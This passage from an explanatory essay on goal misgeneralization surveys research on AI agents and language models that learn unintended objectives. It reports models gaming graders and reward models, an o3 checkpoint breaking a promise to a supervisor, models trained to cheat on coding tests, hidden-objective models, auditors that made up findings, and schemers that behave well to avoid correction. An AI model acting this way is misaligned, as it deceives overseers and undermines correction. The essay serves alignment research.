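The agents also kept their first-stage preferences through the second stage, even for features the second target lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and they developed a much weaker preference for the new feature than they otherwise would have.

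Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that has ten parameters, one for each colour and shape, whereas each agent's network has 4.8 million. An object's value v depends on the parameters for its features, and the agent reaches the object with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). To simulate training, the model adjusts the parameters in the direction that most quickly increases the probability of reaching the target, and stops when the target's value reaches a fixed level.

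A simplified case shows why early objectives persist. Suppose that an object's value is the sum of its two features' numbers, that all numbers start at 0, and that training stops when the target's value is 1:

| | Red | Cross | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| After further training on a red plus | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

When the second stage begins, the red plus already has a value of 1/2 because it is red. It needs another 1/2, which red and plus share equally. The cross keeps its value because no crosses appear. The agent now reaches the red plus reliably, so its performance in the second stage doesn't show that it would prefer the red cross, whose value is 5/4, in a maze with both objects.

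The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature to affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with distracting objects in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two stages.

A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so they did not measure how much agents with the same history differ by chance. Fitting the model requires out-of-distribution tests of many similar agents, which would be expensive if the agents were large language models.

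### Language models and their graders

In reinforcement learning, a language model's reward comes from a grader, usually an automated process that scores its outputs. The model might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards rather than what its developers intend. Similarly, the code-checking system of Friedl and colleagues might learn the engineer's opinion.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separate the objectives by changing what the model believes. They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards a certain style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks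 and compare how often they use the style. If G is the grader, D is the other party, f is the style and ¬f is its opposite, the measure is

rate of f when G prefers f and D prefers ¬f − rate of f when G prefers ¬f and D prefers f

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's taste rather than the users'. The documents need to describe both because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might infer that users shared it, and adopt the style to please them.

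*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports results for four stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose between the early and late stages, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

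Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete the task without it. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
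| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so an ordinary test under those conditions would have made the late model look better.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party and tried to recover which party it was. This mostly worked, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested two models from another group, Redwood Research, whose training had taught them to cheat on coding tests. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted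 by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

The rise during training comes from a single run, and the extra documents might have changed the models in unintended ways. The method also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other objective. These two models could behave very differently without a grader to satisfy.

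### Can counting predict the outcome?

Hubinger and colleagues expect most successful mesa-optimizers to be pseudo-aligned, and they base this on a counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of such arguments: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. They mainly target the argument that AI systems will probably become schemers, which behave well in training so that they can pursue hidden objectives later, but their objection also applies to Hubinger and colleagues' argument.

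Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sample problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. Of all the functions that fit the samples, the share that gets even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. In practice such networks generalize, although counting functions would predict that they fail on new problems. Ordinary training avoids solutions that fail to generalize, even though they exist. Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting the possible outcomes of each kind doesn't help predict which kind training will produce.

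This is a strong objection to treating all functions as equally likely, but it does not show that training favours the intended objective. The CoinRun agent generalized very well to levels it had never seen, but it had learned to go right rather than to collect the coin.

In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger and others replied that we should count the ways a network could implement each function, rather than the functions themselves. Suppose a network stores 1,000 bits. A rule that takes up 100 bits leaves 900 free to have any value, so 2⁹⁰⁰ networks implement it. A memorized table that takes up 600 bits leaves 400 free, so 2⁴⁰⁰ networks implement it. This count predicts that networks will learn general rules, as they do. The counting argument then becomes an argument about simplicity, because simpler rules have more implementations.

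One commenter asked why the number of objectives that fit the data still matters if they are weighted by simplicity. Countless strange objectives would fit a CoinRun training set in which 2% of the coins are in random places, but the agents learned to get the coin, presumably because that was simpler. Another commenter answered that even among simple objectives that fit the data, the unintended ones vastly outnumber the intended ones. Neither had a measure of simplicity for real networks that could settle the disagreement. Belrose and Pope had already warned that "simple" is ambiguous, and that if it just means "likely to result from training", calling an objective simple doesn't explain why training favors it.

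Scheming is different because a system that understands its training could perform well whatever its objective, since good behaviour would help it avoid correction. Every objective would then fit the data, and more examples of good behaviour would not rule any out. The CoinRun agents were not capable of such reasoning, so their success after training with the coin placed randomly in 2% of levels is weak evidence about systems that are. Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, partly because they argue that neural networks' inductive biases disfavour it. That argument is separate from the failure of the counting argument.

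Hubinger and colleagues had also argued from simplicity in 2019, saying that there are so many unintended objectives that some will probably be simpler than the base objective. A reader objected that no single proxy works everywhere in a varied environment. A system would need several proxies and rules for trading them off, which together could easily take longer to describe than the base objective. Human desires, for instance, are much more complicated than "have many descendants".

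The reply was that the base objective would have to be the simplest objective that fits, which is unlikely even with a very large training set. Simplicity also depends on what a system can observe. For a creature that feels pain but has never heard of genes, pain is the simpler concept. Both sides agreed that a preference for short descriptions is safer than a preference for fast computation. As the training data grow to cover more situations, the shortest program that fits them should eventually pursue the base objective, whereas the fastest might look up stored answers and act at random in any new situation.

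The experiments give each side some support. Varying the coin's position made "go right" a worse fit and soon produced agents that went for the coin, but agents in the cheese maze were still drawn to the corner long after it had stopped reliably predicting where the cheese was. The grader's approval is a harder case for the reader's objection, because this one proxy fits every task in which a grader assigns the reward, and adding more varied tasks of this kind would not make it fit any worse.

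## Ways to supply the missing information

Langosco and colleagues made CoinRun agents far more likely to go for the coin by moving it in 2% of training levels, but they already knew that the coin's position was the problem. Developers who don't know which proxy objective a system might learn need another way to find situations that would reveal it. Alternatively, they can look for information that more training levels would not provide, such as a person's choice between candidate objectives or evidence from inside the network.

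### Searching for revealing situations

Hubinger and colleagues suggested adversarial training, which searches a very wide range of environments for those where the system goes wrong and trains it on them. To produce a robustly aligned system, the search would have to find, for every objective that training can reach more easily than the base objective, a situation in which the two disagree and training favours the base objective.

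Hubinger and colleagues expect adversarial training to become exponentially harder as the base objective becomes more complex. If shorter objectives are easier to reach, with length measured in bits, then a 20-bit base objective has up to about a million easier alternatives and a 30-bit one has up to about a billion, because there are 2ᵏ − 1 strings shorter than k bits. They conclude that adversarial training would be very difficult, though not impossible, for a very complicated base objective.

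One environment can eliminate many rivals, so the number of environments needed can be much smaller than the number of rivals. If each new environment eliminated half of the remaining rivals, as in Amin and Singh's tournaments, about 30 environments would be enough for a billion rivals. Finding such informative environments is hard, especially when a rival differs from the base objective only in rare circumstances. A search for bad behaviour would also miss a schemer, which behaves well throughout training.

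Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a version of adversarial training that looks for high regret. Regret is again the shortfall from the best achievable result, here for a policy π in a level θ:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected total reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets 0.99 on average, if it never finds the cheese by chance in the other levels, while a mouse that always reaches the cheese gets 1. Ordinary training maximizes this average only approximately, so if it stops within 0.02 of the maximum, it could produce either mouse.

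The paper's first theorem generalizes this example. A level is distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the proxy can score badly on the intended objective there. If returns lie between 0 and 1, and the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the margin of error ε, ordinary training may produce an agent that pursues the proxy after deployment. Like Lemma 1 of Friedl and colleagues, the theorem shows only that this can happen.

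Minimax regret training instead minimizes the worst regret that an adversary can cause by choosing the levels. The corner mouse now has a regret of 1, because the adversary can put the cheese elsewhere every time. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. An agent within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it meets later. This holds for every proxy, including those the developers never thought of, as long as the adversary can produce the levels that matter.

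Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze tasks. The proxy was the corner in one task and a dish that usually held the cheese in another. The third task resembled Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests. Ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to avoid goal misgeneralization in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task.

The simpler of their two adversaries stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent on them. The other also made small edits to stored levels. Both worked in the corner task when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. With exact regret calculations, the editing adversary worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

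An adversary that only stores levels can't find distinguishing levels if there are none to start from. Editing helped in that case only if the edits could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. Estimating regret was also a weak point. Without exact calculations, the adversary compared the agent's current return with the best return any attempt at that level had achieved, so regret looks small if the agent has never found a good strategy. In the key task, these estimates were so inaccurate that the editing adversary did worse than ordinary training.

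The method also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels that the adversary finds. Developers often write a reward function with ordinary situations in mind, so it may be wrong in the strange ones that the adversary searches for.

### The proxy that variety can favour

Varied training can remove "go to the corner", but it leaves "get the reward" untouched and may even make that proxy more likely.

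A general strategy can be reinforced in every environment. Suppose developers divide a training run of 10,000 steps evenly among 10 environments. A habit that is useful in only one of them gets 1,000 steps of reinforcement. With 1,000 environments, it gets 10. Thinking about what the reward is for can be reinforced in all 10,000 steps in both cases, provided that what the system learns in one environment carries over to others.

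The essay *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore when this advantage is enough. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough. On logarithmic scales, the diversity required is roughly linear in the starting probability. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, provides a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

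Experiments have not settled whether this happens in practice. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 increasingly sided with the grader over one training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an openly documented language model. It compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Both studies compared stages of training rather than more and less varied training, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety.

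### Keeping several hypotheses open

Developers can also train a system to learn several rules that fit the data, then choose between them later. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method for doing this with classifiers, called DivDis, which uses labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new setting.

Suppose that a classifier has to recognize doors. Its labelled pictures show only red doors, marked "yes", and blue boxes, marked "no". The unlabelled pictures also include blue doors and red boxes. DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimizes

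Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

L(fᵢ) is the error of head i on the labelled pictures, so every head has to fit them. I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Minimizing it makes the heads follow different rules. A head could also minimize it by giving the same answer to every unlabelled picture, since a constant answer reveals nothing about another head's. The last term prevents this by penalizing a head whose proportions of "yes" and "no" are far from those expected. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two penalties.

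If the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of all four kinds of picture, these two heads satisfy every term:

| | Red door | Blue box | Blue door | Red box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head that recognizes doors | yes | no | yes | no |
| Head that recognizes red things | yes | no | no | yes |

When one head outputs "yes", the other is equally likely to output "yes" or "no", so their mutual information is zero. If both heads detected doors, their mutual information would be one bit, the maximum for yes-or-no outputs.

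To disambiguate, a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the developers keep the head that labels the most of them correctly. In this example, one blue door is enough. Lee and colleagues also let a person choose a head by looking at which parts of a picture each one relies on. They tested the method on images and text where a misleading cue matched the labels perfectly, such as photographs in which waterbirds always appeared against water. DivDis found heads that used the intended feature, and choosing them took very little extra labelling.

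The method depends on the new data separating the cues. If almost all the new doors were also red, a head for doors and a head for redness would still share a lot of information, and the penalty would push at least one of them towards another rule.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a related idea to an agent. In concept extrapolation, as they call it, a system extends the concepts it learned in training to new environments. Their agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. An algorithm called ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

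ACE can then show a person one image that scores highly under each candidate. Choosing between them supplies a single bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward function, and the researchers tested it on 50,000 new levels. They also tested a "prudent" version that received no human choice and maximized the average of the two candidates:

| Agent | Share of levels in which it got the coin |
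|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% |

An agent that ignores the coin still gets it in more than half of the levels, as the first row shows, so the raw percentages need care. Armstrong and colleagues count only the gain over this baseline, which is 16.2 points for ACE and 3.6 for the standard agent, and therefore describe a more than fourfold improvement. They also give a more direct sign that the objective changed. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. They did not test an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 28% reflects a lack of skill.

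ACE is proprietary, and the paper came from Aligned AI, a company with a commercial interest in the algorithm's success. The paper describes the algorithm's inputs and outputs but not how it generates its candidates, so outsiders cannot check how much the result depends on CoinRun having one obvious alternative to the coin. The game also suits the prudent version, because an agent can usually get the coin and then go to the right-hand end. Averaging would be less useful if achieving one objective ruled out the other.

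DivDis and ACE work only if the intended objective is among the candidates. The candidates "colour" and "shape" would not have described the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found relying on just the red or green value of a pixel. Someone must also be able to recognize the right candidate. In the code-checking example, one head might predict correctness and another the engineer's opinion. If the engineer labelled the examples on which the heads disagreed, the labels would favour the wrong head.

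A language model might supply some of the missing information. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave GPT-4 Turbo sample runs from the maze where the cheese is always near one corner. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The researchers then varied the cheese's position across the whole maze, recorded 158 runs by the partly trained agent, and asked GPT-4 to pick the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's answers and used that model to finish training the agent in the original maze.

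The agent did better in the test for seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training, but not when the cheese was always in the corner. In that maze, rewards for cheese and for the corner lead to the same behaviour, so even choosing the correct one would not change what the agent practises. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by continuing to train the agent in the new levels.

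### Evidence from inside the model

The impossibility results of Friedl and colleagues cover only training methods that are indifferent between equally capable agents. A method that examines a network's internals need not be indifferent, because two networks can behave identically but compute that behaviour differently. The mesa-optimizer that maximizes button presses ranks plans by predicted presses, while the one that maximizes lamplight ranks them by predicted light. A tool that could read these predictions would distinguish the two mesa-optimizers without anyone cutting the wire.

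Friedl and colleagues suggest using such tools to give feedback in training, but leave this to future work. The tools would have to be accurate, and a system might learn to evade them. Hubinger and colleagues warned that training on internal evidence may require a process better at finding problems than the system is at hiding them.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find an objective that others had deliberately hidden in a language model. They trained the model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers in training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases. It also began exploiting others that appeared only in the documents, so its objective was better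 described as doing whatever reward models score highly than as a list of rewarded habits.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had access to its internals and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. One of the tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's internal activity into many separate features that people can try to interpret.

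The result suggests that behaviour alone was a poor guide, but it doesn't show how much the internal evidence contributed. The successful teams could also search the training data, which contained documents describing the biases the model exploited. If an objective arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents. The teams also knew there was something to find. With only four teams and one model, the experiment cannot measure how often an audit would miss a hidden objective or report one that does not exist.

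Automated auditors could make many more investigations practical, although most of them examine only behaviour. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question models whose instructions contained a hidden behaviour. The trained model scored 72.7 on their measure of audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the more powerful Claude Opus 4.6. But their first two reward schemes had produced auditors that learned to satisfy the scoring rather than to investigate well: they made up alarming findings or stated conclusions they had not established. Comparing pairs of investigations worked better, and including models with no hidden behaviour kept false alarms rare. Rosu and Wang also note that auditing systems already in use largely fail on models that other researchers had trained to resist them.

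### Instructions that change what the data teach

The remedies so far add evidence about the objective. Another approach is to change the inductive bias, so that the model learns a different objective from the same ambiguous answers. With language models, a one-sentence instruction can be enough to change the bias.

In the simplest experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on answers that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. The answers don't show whether the developers want Spanish, capitals or both, and a model trained on them in the ordinary way picks up both habits. The researchers then added an instruction to the training examples, telling the model that it always speaks Spanish, and left the answers unchanged. When they removed the instruction after training, the model wrote in capitals but in English.

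This probably happens because a model that follows instructions would answer in Spanish anyway, so training puts little pressure on it to change its default language. The instruction doesn't ask for capitals, so the model has to learn those as a general habit. The method gets its name from its use against bad behaviour, where developers ask for the unwanted trait during training so that the model is less likely to show it when nobody asks.

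The same reasoning might help with reward-seeking. If a flawed grader rewards cheating on a coding test but the instructions forbid it, a model that aims for a high grade scores higher than one that does as its developers ask. If the instructions permit cheating, both can earn full reward, and training no longer favours the reward-seeking model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the general point that inoculation prompting can help aligned motivations compete with those that aim directly at reward.

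Developers can only inoculate a model against a trait they can name, so the method doesn't help with a proxy that nobody has noticed. The model can also still produce the trait, and a user's instruction that resembles the one in training might bring it back. The method relies on the model already understanding the instruction and tending to follow it. The CoinRun agent had no language, so telling it that the coin's position was a coincidence could not have helped.
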